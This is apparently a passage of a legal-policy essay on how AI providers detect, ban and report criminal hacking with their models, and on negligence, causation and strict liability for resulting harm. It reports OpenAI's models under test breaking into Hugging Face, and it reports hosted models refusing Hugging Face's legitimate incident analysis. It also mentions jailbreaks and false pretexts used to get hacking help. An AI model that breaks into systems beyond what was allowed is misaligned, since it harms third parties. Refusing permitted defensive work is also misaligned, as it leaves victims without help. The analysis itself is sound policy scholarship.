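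Providers can miss attacks even in their own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI did not find out until a week later, as Forlini reports. OpenAI has since added more monitoring of agents and isolated its test environments better.

### Closing accounts and warning victims

Once a provider is confident it has found an attacker, it can easily ban the account and cut off access immediately, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. But a mistaken ban could stop an innocent company's work, particularly if an attacker was using its stolen API key. Providers therefore have reason to investigate first, though the attack may continue while they do.

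Banned users can also open another account or steal another key, and the attackers in the Mexican case may have continued after they were banned. No one can say how well bans work until providers publish how often banned users come back.

Warning the victim can help even after the attacker has moved to another model, because the victim can change stolen passwords, fix the vulnerability and look for anything the intruder left behind. A provider that can identify the target may not know whether it agreed to a security test, but sending a short message to ask would take little effort.

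Providers' practice is less settled on notifying victims than on banning accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* sets out six steps, from detecting misuse to banning accounts and improving safeguards. In the last step, the company shares what it has learned with governments, other investigators and the public "when relevant". The list does not mention victims. Anthropic sometimes does more than this, as it did in the espionage case, but it has published no deadline for notifying targets.

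Anthropic's commitments to the US government are firmer. After the June order, it promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to give them its reports on attackers before publication. Officials might pass a warning on to a victim, but this would take extra time, and a victim outside the United States might have to wait for a second government to act.

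Providers already have a routine for reporting software flaws. When Astra found two previously unknown flaws during a test, OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Security researchers normally do the same, and they generally don't need a contract with the maintainers first. A provider could report a break-in it discovers in much the same way.

### What safeguards cost defenders

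Safeguards hindered Hugging Face while it was responding to the break-in by OpenAI's models. The company wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this meant sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and that the hosted models it first tried blocked the requests. Hugging Face later identified those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

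Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data from leaving its systems. Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours and says it would usually have taken days. It said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised other defenders to have a model ready to run on their own computers before an attack.

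Anthropic's classification suggests that these refusals were mistakes, because it lists log analysis and responding to a break-in as benign uses, which Fable 5's classifiers are not supposed to block. But a log of an attack contains the same commands as the attack, so a filter that reacts to those commands can easily block the investigation too. In October, Anthropic was still telling ordinary users that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis, and advising security professionals whose work was blocked to apply for verification.

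That advice is sound for a company with a permanent security team, which can apply in advance. It does little for a small clinic or charity that doesn't think about access until it is attacked, when even seven business days is too long to wait. Such an organisation is also unlikely to have the hardware or staff to run a large open-weight model. A provider could reduce this harm by offering victims closely monitored emergency access, or by training its classifiers to recognise when a user is investigating an attack. Attackers would try to pose as victims, so emergency access would have to be narrow. For instance, the model could explain what a malicious program does but not improve it.

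### Can safeguards stop a skilled attacker?

Rescorla says it is not practical to prevent sophisticated users from misusing AI models. He considers guardrails on hosted models "modestly effective" because researchers keep finding new jailbreaks and attackers can use open-weight models instead. AISI's evidence supports him on prevention. Its experts have broken every system they have tested, and a state's hackers could easily put in six hours of work.

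But many attackers have fewer resources than a state. Many of the people whose accounts Anthropic banned had little technical skill, and a delay of several hours could deter some of them or send them to a weaker model. The difference between a $58 universal jailbreak and none at all would matter to them. The default block on penetration testing would matter too, because several of the attackers described earlier needed only a false story to get a model's help.

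One skilled person can undo much of this protection by sharing a jailbreak. How much protection remains then depends on how quickly the provider learns of the jailbreak and fixes the weakness. Anthropic invites outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 and has said it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. AISI's testers also tell developers about the problems they find (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

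A real attack is also longer than most tests. In a case like the Mexican break-ins, a jailbreak has to keep working through thousands of commands, and every request gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked over several steps, but its testers presumably did not have to worry about losing their account partway through.

Skilled attackers can also build some of what they need themselves. Riegler and colleagues put a very small open-weight model inside a program that searched code for suspicious patterns, tried known kinds of exploit and checked which ones caused a crash. Together, the model and the program found all nine flaws that the researchers had planted in a piece of software. Without the hand-built parts, the model produced no confirmed crashes and correctly pointed to only two of the flaws. This suggests that a refusal hinders someone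 who can write good tools less than someone who relies on the model for everything. The experiment does not show that a small model can replace Fable or Astra, because planted flaws are easier to find than those in well-maintained software.

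## When is a provider negligent for what criminal users do?

Suppose a criminal opens an account with a provider, claims to work for a security firm, and uses the provider's model to attack a hospital. In the first week, the model finds a flaw in the hospital's remote-access system and extracts staff passwords. On the eighth day, it writes a program that copies patient records and scrambles the hospital's files. The provider's monitoring software flags the account on the second day, but nobody at the company reads the alert until the ninth. By then the hospital has cancelled operations and lost $7 million. The police cannot find the criminal, so the hospital sues the provider for negligence.

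Besides duty, breach and causation, the hospital has to prove that it suffered a kind of harm for which courts award compensation. Each American state has its own tort law, so the hospital might win in one state and lose in another. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) discuss a similar case in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, in which a company releases a model without reasonably effective safeguards and a criminal uses it to write a destructive computer worm. They thought it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law, but they found little if any case law on general-purpose models.

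People harmed by chatbot users have begun to sue. One woman alleges that ChatGPT helped her former boyfriend write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026). Another suit alleges that ChatGPT gave a woman a plan for murdering her husband (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). Both cases involve a chatbot that allegedly encouraged a user's delusions, so they are an imperfect guide to a hacking case. The suits over the Hugging Face break-in concern a model that OpenAI was testing, rather than one used by a criminal customer (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026; Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

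### Did the provider owe the hospital a duty?

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, this duty doesn't depend on a contract, and a company owes it to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. The hospital could easily show that the provider owed it this duty if the provider's own employees had carelessly damaged the hospital's computers, but this is harder to show when a criminal did the damage.

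Judges hesitate to hold one party liable for another's crime, partly because the criminal chose to commit it and is much more to blame. They also worry about disrupting ordinary business. Shops, phone companies and car dealers all help some criminals without meaning to, and they could not operate normally if they had to investigate every customer.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, discusses this worry in its commentary on section 19. In a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, the commentary says that a shop can foresee that some buyers will misuse cars or guns, but that it would be "troublesome" to send every claim about poor screening of customers to a jury. A judge should therefore decide first whether public policy favours a duty. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers have no duty to find out whether their customers have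 valid driving licences.

A judge can refuse to recognise a duty even if the harm was easy to foresee. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that employers had no duty to prevent workers from catching COVID-19 and infecting their families at home. The court accepted that such infections were foreseeable, but feared the burden a duty would place on employers and the community. A provider with hundreds of millions of users could make a similar argument.

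Two sections of the Restatement set out when someone may have to guard against another person's misconduct. Under section 19, conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably combines with or enables somebody else's wrongdoing, as when someone lends a car to an obviously drunk driver. Under section 37, people who have not created a risk have no duty to protect others unless an exception applies, such as a jailer's responsibility for prisoners. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, likewise says that there is usually no duty to prevent crimes by third parties, but that there can be one if the defendant had custody of the criminal or actively increased the danger.

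The dispute is therefore about whether the provider increased the danger or merely failed to stop it. The provider would say that the criminal created the danger and that it sold him the same general-purpose service that millions of people use lawfully. The hospital would reply that the provider, unlike a dealer who sells a car to a getaway driver, kept helping during the crime. Its model found the flaw, wrote the program and answered every request, and the provider could have stopped it at any time.

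A judge might find it hard to generalise here because "help" covers so much. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches a beginner to code well enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet, and another that helps someone send malicious software to more people by making email more efficient. He thinks it highly implausible that the developer should be liable merely for making such help available. The hospital has a better case because the model worked on this particular break-in.

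Some people in the industry would reject any duty. Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who has argued that liability should attach to specific applications, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption indefensible, but he also thinks judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early. Much of the benefit of foundation models goes to people who don't pay the provider, so a provider that feared liability might withhold useful abilities. He adds that misuse of such a versatile technology is hard to foresee fully and therefore hard to insure against.

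A court could meet much of this concern by recognising a narrow duty to respond with reasonable care once there are strong signs that a particular account is attacking someone. The provider would not have to investigate every customer's purpose. The hospital would benefit from this rule because the provider's software had flagged the criminal on the second day.

### Did the provider take reasonable care?

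If the provider has a duty, the hospital must identify something a reasonably careful provider would have done. The break-in alone doesn't prove negligence, because careful companies also fail to stop crimes. The hospital's best argument is that somebody at the provider should have read the alert sooner.

The test for negligence is objective, so by Choi's account an AI developer could not excuse itself by saying it did not know about a commonly used technique, but it would not have to adopt research that was not yet well established. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts usually treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Following those standards is not a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless, as Judge Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without radios.

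Choi suggests that courts might instead judge AI developers by the standard they already use for doctors and lawyers. A doctor who follows an accepted school of practice is usually not negligent, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The same standard would let providers try different safeguards while experts disagree about which work best. But it would make it harder for the hospital to challenge a bad practice that several providers shared.

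Hand gave a more general way to think about precautions in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

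B < P × L

Strictly, the right-hand side should be the harm that the precaution would prevent, since few precautions remove a risk completely.

Suppose a provider expects criminals to use its model for 20 successful intrusions a year, each causing $1 million of harm. These figures are invented. An additional check on suspicious accounts would cost $4 million a year and stop 30% of the intrusions:

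- Expected harm without the check: 20 × $1 million = $20 million
- Harm that the check prevents: 30% × $20 million = $6 million
- Cost of the check: $4 million

The check prevents more harm than it costs, so leaving it out is negligent under the formula, even though 14 of the 20 intrusions would still succeed. A provider therefore can't defend itself just by showing that skilled attackers get past every known safeguard.

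Whether the provider was negligent depends on what the court counts as a cost. If the check also blocked legitimate security work worth $2.5 million, its total burden would be $6.5 million, and omitting the check would be reasonable. Lost legitimate work is the provider's best argument against very strict filters, which can also hinder hospitals' own defenders. It is a weaker excuse for ignoring an alert, because an employee can read an alert without blocking anyone until the evidence is clear.

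The provider might answer that its software produces thousands of alerts and that most are false. That could be a good defence if the alert about the criminal looked like all the others. But suppose reviewing the 10,000 most serious alerts each year would cost $50 per alert, or $500,000 in total. The reviews would prevent as much loss as they cost if they stopped one $1 million intrusion every two years. The hospital would want to know how the provider ranked its alerts, how many people reviewed them, and whether managers had refused to hire more reviewers.

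Nobody has reliable figures for the number of intrusions or for how many a given check would stop. Judges usually ask juries whether the defendant was reasonably careful, without giving them the formula. The formula is still useful because, to apply it, each side has to say what the missing precaution would have cost and achieved.

### What if the attacker would have used another model?

Now suppose that half of the criminals the check stops would switch to another company's model and succeed. The check still blocks six intrusions attempted with the provider's model, but three of them happen anyway, so it saves only $3 million and costs $4 million. The provider is then no longer negligent for leaving it out. With these figures, the check is worth its cost only if fewer than one third of the blocked attackers switch successfully.

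There is a good case for considering whether criminals could switch to another model, because a check that only sends them elsewhere burdens honest customers without protecting anyone. Ramakrishnan expects this problem to grow as dangerous abilities spread. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's April 2026 prediction that Chinese open-weight models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's then-newest model within a year and a half. Ramakrishnan argues that once such models are common, releasing another one may help defenders more than attackers.

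But attackers who switch may do less damage. If the three who switch in the example have to use a weaker model and cause only $500,000 of harm each, the check saves another $1.5 million. That brings the total saving to $4.5 million, which again exceeds the cost. Switching might also delay an attacker long enough for the hospital to notice the intrusion. So evidence that another model existed doesn't by itself show that switching would have cancelled the benefit.

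Counting every switch to another provider would also let careless companies use each other's carelessness as an excuse. Two providers in the same position might each omit the check because their criminal users could move to the other. If both adopted it, and criminals had nowhere else to go, together they would spend $8 million and save $12 million.

Courts could avoid this by letting a provider point to an equally useful open-weight model that anyone can already download, since nobody can now add safeguards to those copies, but not to a rival hosted model that lacks the same reasonable check. The provider should also have to produce the evidence, because it knows far more than the hospital about how its model compares with others. This rule would keep the formula focused on harm without excusing a provider because its rivals omit the same check, though no American court seems to have adopted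 it for AI.

### Did the failure cause the harm?

The hospital must next show that it would probably have escaped the harm if the provider had been careful. Lawyers call this but-for causation. Choi notes that this becomes difficult to show when a developer argues that more safety measures would not have prevented the injury.

The $4 million check in the example would have stopped 30% of intrusions. A hospital that knows nothing else about its attacker can therefore show only a 30% chance that the check would have protected it, and it needs to show more than 50%. So all 20 victims could lose their cases, even though the provider was negligent and the check would have saved six of them. Some states let patients claim for a lost chance of recovery when a doctor is negligent, but courts have mostly confined that rule to medicine.

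The hospital in the imagined case has better evidence, because the software had identified this attacker. If an employee of the provider had closed his account on the second day, the model would not have written the destructive program on the eighth. The provider could still argue that the attacker would have opened another account or used another model. A jury would have to consider how skilled he was, which alternatives were available, and whether he could have finished before the hospital found him.

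Many victims would lack the evidence for a negligence claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. A hospital that suspects a particular provider can demand the provider's records in a lawsuit, but under zero data retention the prompts and answers may no longer exist.

The hospital must also show proximate cause, which limits liability to harm that is not too remote from the defendant's carelessness. Courts are now less likely to treat a later crime as breaking the connection between the carelessness and the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the modern trend as excusing the defendant only if the misuse was unforeseeable. The older Restatement (Second) of Torts explains that a foreseeable crime often doesn't excuse the defendant, because the danger of that crime may be the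 reason for taking the precaution. Providers monitor accounts because customers may use them for hacking, so it would be odd to excuse poor monitoring on the ground that a customer did so.

Much depends on how broadly a court describes what the provider should have foreseen. The provider might argue that it could not have predicted this flaw or this sequence of commands. The hospital would argue that the provider only needed to predict that criminals would use the model to break into organisations. Choi supports the broader description, because the exact way an injury happens usually doesn't matter if its general nature was foreseeable. He adds that courts have sometimes treated hijacking by malicious users as foreseeable.

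Foreseeability can arise when a court considers duty, breach and proximate cause, so a victim may have to win the same argument several times. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) proposes that courts accept in advance, at the duty stage, that autonomous agents may foreseeably cause injury through misuse, malfunction or misalignment. Courts would still examine the facts of each case when deciding breach and proximate cause. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would help an injured patient more than a hospital that lost money.

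AI providers would now struggle to argue that attacks on hospitals are unforeseeable. *Anthropic says attacker used AI tool in widespread hacks* (The Star, 2025) reported that the 2025 extortion campaign hit healthcare providers and exposed healthcare data. Anthropic also published its own account of the campaign, which its rivals could read.

Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and using such reports against their publishers adds to that threat. A court could reduce this problem by asking what any reasonable provider should have known, because a company would then gain less by not looking into the risks. But an internal report about a danger would still be valuable evidence for the hospital, so the company would have some reason not to write one.

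### Which losses can the hospital recover?

Much of the hospital's harm is financial, and negligence law covers financial harm only in narrow circumstances. The hospital may have lost millions of dollars even if its computers work perfectly once staff have restored the files.

Lawyers call a financial loss "pure" if it does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly approved a company's accounts, and a lender who relied on them lost money. New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to the lender for negligence. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, which kept the ship out of service. The US Supreme Court refused compensation to a business that had hired the ship but did not own it. Ramakrishnan says the rule against recovering pure financial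 losses in negligence remains very much in force.

Courts fear that liability for every financial consequence of a mistake would have no clear limit. If the attack on the hospital also delayed a payment to a supplier, and the supplier then lost a contract, the supplier's customers might want compensation too. Choi adds that courts often think businesses should divide such risks by contract. That reasoning is weak here because the hospital never had a chance to negotiate with the provider.

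The hospital's losses might divide like this:

| Loss | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A patient suffers injury because doctors cannot see her records | She could claim for physical harm, if she proves the rest of her case |
| The attack ruins a medical machine | The hospital could claim for the machine and for income lost because of the damage |
| The attack deletes or scrambles files | Courts may disagree about whether this counts as property damage |
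| The hospital cancels operations and pays investigators, with no physical damage | Usually pure economic loss, which is hard to recover |
| The criminal steals patient records | Some courts allow negligence claims over data breaches, but mainly against the organisation that held the data |

The hospital would argue that the scrambled files were damaged property and that its other losses resulted from that damage. The provider would argue that the hospital lost only the use of some information and the income that depended on it. Whether the hospital recovers most of the $7 million could depend on which argument the court accepts.

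Choi says a minority of courts make exceptions, allowing claims for pure economic loss if they can limit the claims in an identifiable way, and that data-breach cases have become a notable exception. The hospital could argue that it was the attacker's chosen target, unlike a distant supplier that suffered because someone else's computers failed. Compensating the direct target would not require courts to compensate everyone who did business with it.

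Ramakrishnan proposes a further exception that would require developers to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person had committed them. An agent that broke into a hospital would seem to fit, but a model that merely taught someone to code would not. His main examples involve models that misbehave, so a court would still have to decide whether the exception covers an agent that follows a criminal's instructions. He is also proposing a change in the law, which a trial judge might not feel free to adopt.

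Even a successful claim might not cover the whole loss. Suppose the jury finds the criminal 70% responsible, the provider 20%, and the hospital 10% because it had failed to repair its remote-access system. In a state where each party pays only its own share, the provider would owe $1.4 million of the hospital's $7 million loss. Some states make a defendant who carelessly failed to prevent a crime pay the criminal's share as well. Which rule applies could matter more to the hospital than the argument about the standard of care, because the hospital will probably never collect anything from the criminal.

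### Section 230 and free speech

The provider may argue that federal law protects it regardless of state negligence law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which is why a victim usually cannot sue a social network over a user's defamatory post.

Section 230 may not protect a provider that argues the criminal supplied the instructions and the model only processed them, because the model wrote the program itself. Choi reports substantial doubts that Section 230 covers an AI system's own output, and a growing number of courts have allowed claims about how an online service is designed. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) says that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots. The defence looks weaker still for an agent that helps break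 into a server, since the hospital is complaining about the break-in, not about something the provider published.

AI companies have also argued that their chatbots' answers are speech under the First Amendment. *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a *New York Times* article, mentions both defences and adds that it is unclear how they apply when an AI system acts on outside systems instead of just answering questions.

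The speech argument is strongest when a model provides general information. Holding publishers liable whenever a reader misused a chemistry or security textbook would threaten a great deal of valuable speech. A model that explains how a common type of software flaw works provides much the same information as a security textbook. The provider could also argue that people have a right to receive such information, even if the model itself has no rights.

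Commands sent to a hospital's server are much harder to describe as a contribution to public debate. The First Amendment does not generally protect words used to carry out a crime, and it does not protect every instruction manual. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed murder victims' families to sue the publisher of a guide for contract killers. The publisher had accepted, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. A provider that forbids hacking has no such intention, so the decision only partly helps the hospital.

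In the 2025 case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a boy who had killed himself, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled. How the imagined hospital frames its claim may matter most, because a claim that the provider should have closed a flagged account restricts much less speech than a claim that it should never have taught its model about computer security.

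### Did the provider aid and abet the attack?

The hospital might also claim that the provider knowingly helped the criminal. This claim is separate from negligence and requires more proof of what the provider knew, but it could make the provider responsible for the criminal's own wrong.

The main modern precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). After a terrorist killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism law. The family alleged that the companies knew the Islamic State group was using their platforms and had not done enough to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and the companies had provided the group with the same general service as billions of other users.

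The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so strong evidence of one could partly make up for weaker evidence of the other. It also noted that the family had identified no duty to cut off customers using a service for illegal purposes. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* quotes the Court as saying that otherwise "ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods and services".

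The hospital's case involves a closer connection between the service and the attack than the family's did. The criminal used the model to break into the hospital, whereas nobody alleged that the terrorists had planned the nightclub attack on Twitter. But until the ninth day the provider had only an unread alert. That may show carelessness, but it is poor evidence of a conscious decision to help. The claim would be much stronger if an employee had read the alert, understood that a hospital was under attack, and left the account open to keep the customer's business.

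Since then, the U.S. Supreme Court has limited a related kind of liability in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox, an internet provider, had received 163,148 notices of copyright infringement on its customers' connections in about two years. Sony said that Cox had ended service for only 32 subscribers over infringement, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox. It held that the music companies had to show that Cox intended its service to be used for infringement, not just that Cox knew about infringement and failed to stop it. They could show intent by proving either that Cox encouraged infringement or that the service had no substantial lawful use.

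An AI provider would easily pass that test if it applied to hacking, since its models have many lawful uses and its rules forbid attacks. But *Cox* is a copyright decision. The U.S. Supreme Court also stressed that internet providers know little about how customers use their connections and cannot directly control it, whereas a provider of a hosted model may be able to read the commands and refuse the next one. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but did not join the majority's reasoning.

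In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled out another possible claim for some foreign victims. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement had accused Cisco of supplying surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government persecute them. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) reports that the Court held 6–3 that judges cannot create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, and that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* concludes that the ruling largely ends such suits in American courts. A dissident hacked by a foreign state would therefore probably have to rely on other law.

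All three decisions interpret federal statutes, or rules the Court has developed around them. They do not prevent a state court from holding a provider liable for its own negligence, which requires neither intent nor actual knowledge. State judges may still adopt the Court's reasoning, especially its reluctance to make providers of general services liable for whatever their customers do.

### Must the provider warn the hospital?

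In a slightly different case, an employee reads the alert on the third day, confirms that someone is breaking into the hospital, and closes the account, but the provider tells nobody. Five days later the criminal uses the stolen passwords and a different model to encrypt the hospital's files.

The provider would rely on the rule that people have no general duty to rescue strangers. Choi gives the example of a passer-by, who may legally ignore someone in danger. *Taamneh* offers some further support, because if the law imposes no general duty to cut off a criminal customer, a judge might be reluctant to create a duty to warn the customer's victims.

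The hospital would answer that the provider was not a passer-by, because the thief had used its model to steal the passwords. Under section 39 of the Restatement (Third), someone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm may have to take reasonable care to reduce it, even if that conduct was not negligent. The passwords still worked after the provider closed the account. A hospital can also argue more convincingly than most businesses that a break-in puts people in physical danger, since doctors may lose access to records and equipment.

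The provider's relationship with the criminal could also give it a duty to protect victims. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A provider's relationship with its customers is much more distant than a therapist's with a patient, but the provider may have a clearer record of what a customer is doing than a therapist has of what a patient intends. There is no settled rule on whether this relationship is enough to create a duty.

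A provider that promises to warn victims may also acquire a duty to do so carefully, particularly if someone relies on the promise. Anthropic has notified some targets of attacks, but a hospital that did not know of this practice would have little basis for claiming that it relied on it.

If a court did recognise a duty, the Hand formula would strongly favour warning in a clear case. Suppose finding the right contact and sending a message costs $500 and has only a 1% chance of preventing a $1 million loss. The expected saving is still $10,000. Warning costs more when the provider cannot identify the target or tell whether the target has agreed to a test, and many false alarms could lead hospitals to ignore warnings.

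Customers' privacy is a weaker objection, because the provider could say which system is under attack and which passwords to change without naming the customer. A court could also limit the duty to cases where the provider's staff have good evidence of an unauthorised break-in and know whom to contact. The provider would then have to tell the hospital what the provider's employee already knew on the third day, when there was still time to change the passwords, but it would not have to search for every possible victim.

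## Should a careful provider still pay?

Suppose instead that the provider in the hospital case was careful. It used the best filters available, and an employee read the alert within an hour and closed the account. But the criminal had found a new jailbreak and needed only an afternoon to scramble the hospital's files, and the hospital still lost $7 million. Its negligence claim would fail because nobody at the provider was careless, but under strict liability the provider would have to pay.

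American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities they call ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI belongs in the same category as dynamite blasting and the handling of nuclear waste. The law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing the most advanced models to keeping wild animals, according to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026).

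### The argument for strict liability

The first premise is that some risk remains after everyone has taken reasonable care. A careful blasting crew can still send debris somewhere unexpected. Porcaro thinks safeguards on AI models are bound to be imperfect too. The AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, which supports his view.

In the earlier example, a check that cost $4 million stopped six of 20 intrusions, each of which would have cost a victim $1 million. A provider that adopts the check owes the other 14 victims nothing under negligence and $14 million under strict liability. It would still adopt the check under strict liability, because its total cost of $18 million is less than the $20 million it would otherwise owe. Both rules therefore lead to the same decision about this precaution, but strict liability also gives the provider a reason to look for precautions that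 no court would yet require, or to release less.

Weil thinks negligence law fails to account for the decision to release a model in the first place. Economists make a similar point about driving. A truck driver who takes a long, scenic route to the shops puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find him negligent for choosing it. If he had to pay for every accident he caused, he would take the scenic route only when the view was worth the extra risk.

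Ramakrishnan replies that the decision to release a product can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for instance, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. This is a good answer about dangerous releases, but it doesn't help the victims of a model that does more good than harm, since releasing that model would be reasonable.

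The second premise is that courts cannot easily judge what care was possible. Porcaro worries that judges and juries would have to decipher cutting-edge research. Weil adds that because AI models are opaque, victims would struggle to prove that a safety test the provider did not run would have prevented their injuries. Under strict liability, the hospital would only have to show that the attack would not have happened without the model. The provider could still argue that the criminal would have used another model.

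Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax the rules on causation when the defendant was clearly at fault. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crew member who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The court awarded full damages, even though nobody could prove that a search would have saved him. Ramakrishnan also values negligence cases for what they reveal, since victims who must prove fault have a reason to investigate a company's decisions. He cites research suggesting that the resulting bad publicity can deter companies more than the damages do.

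The third premise is that whoever profits from a dangerous activity should bear its costs. The English judges in *Powell v. Fall* (1880) applied this view to a traction engine whose sparks had set fire to a farmer's hay. They reasoned that the owner of a profitable engine could afford to compensate the farmer, and that the public was better off without an unprofitable one.

### Benefits the provider cannot collect

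Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability would charge a provider for all the harm its model does, while much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a provider answers 10,000 requests to find flaws in software. Each answer is worth $8 to the customer and $22 to people whose data the software holds. Despite reasonable safeguards, one answer leads to a $100,000 break-in. These figures are invented:

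- Benefit to customers: 10,000 × $8 = $80,000
- Benefit to other people: 10,000 × $22 = $220,000
- Harm to the victim: $100,000

Society gains $200,000 overall. But even if the provider charged customers the full $8, it would collect $80,000 and owe $100,000, so it would do better to refuse these requests. Under negligence, it could keep answering them.

If each answer were worth $12 to the customer, the provider could raise its price, compensate the victim and still make money. So the objection is weaker when customers receive most of the benefit and would pay for it, and strongest for security work and free tools, which benefit many people who pay nothing.

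Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven makers of useful products, such as vaccines, out of the market. An AI provider might stay in business but make its model too cautious. If it had to pay whenever someone misused a piece of code, it might refuse to write that code even for the many well-meaning users.

Weil would deal with this through grants, tax credits or prizes for beneficial AI development. But a general grant wouldn't change the provider's decision in the example. The provider would keep the grant whether or not it answered the requests, and would still lose $20,000 by answering them. Ramakrishnan says only a subsidy aimed at particular capabilities in particular circumstances would work, and he doubts a legislature could design one.

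He mostly sets aside fairness between the provider and the victim. One of his reasons is that overall harm and benefit may matter more for dangers such as a biological catastrophe. That reason is less persuasive for a $7 million break-in. If the public benefits from a model, it is hard to see why one hospital should bear the cost. His better reason is that a rule can also be unfair to people who lose access to useful defensive tools. A public compensation fund could pay the hospital without discouraging useful releases, though Ramakrishnan doubts that such a fund should cover only injuries caused by AI.

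### Bankruptcy, insurance and open weights

Strict liability can also fail to encourage care when the possible harm is larger than everything the company owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a disaster that would cost $200 billion. It can choose among three sets of precautions. The table uses his figures to work out the developer's expected costs under strict liability, treating $5 billion as the most it could ever pay:

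| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of disaster | Expected payment to victims | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The basic precautions are cheapest for the developer, even though moving to the comprehensive ones would cost $190 million and prevent $1.8 billion of expected harm. But under a negligence rule, if courts accept the advanced precautions as reasonable, a developer that adopts them pays $50 million and owes victims nothing, compared with a total of $60 million for the basic set.

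Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage the comprehensive precautions too, but on these figures it would not encourage them enough. Even if courts required the developer to spend $200 million to avoid liability, it would save money by choosing the basic set and risking bankruptcy. Besides, his argument concerns disasters. A leading provider could easily pay the hospital's $7 million, so the risk of bankruptcy is no reason to refuse compensation for an ordinary attack.

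Insurance could spread the cost, though Ramakrishnan thinks misuse is hard to insure against. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's highest court refused to hold a manufacturer liable for dangers in other companies' products used with its own, partly because it doubted that the manufacturer could insure against them. Hacking may be easier for providers to insure against than other misuse, since they have records of hundreds of attackers that they could use to estimate losses.

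Strict liability could also encourage riskier releases. A victim can often trace an attack through a hosted model's records, but is much less likely to prove that an attacker used a particular open-weight model on a private computer. A developer might therefore publish its weights partly to avoid claims. Developers have the same incentive under negligence, but a court can then hold that the open release was itself careless. Ramakrishnan sees no similar deterrent under strict liability.

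### Does a criminal's attack fit the rule?

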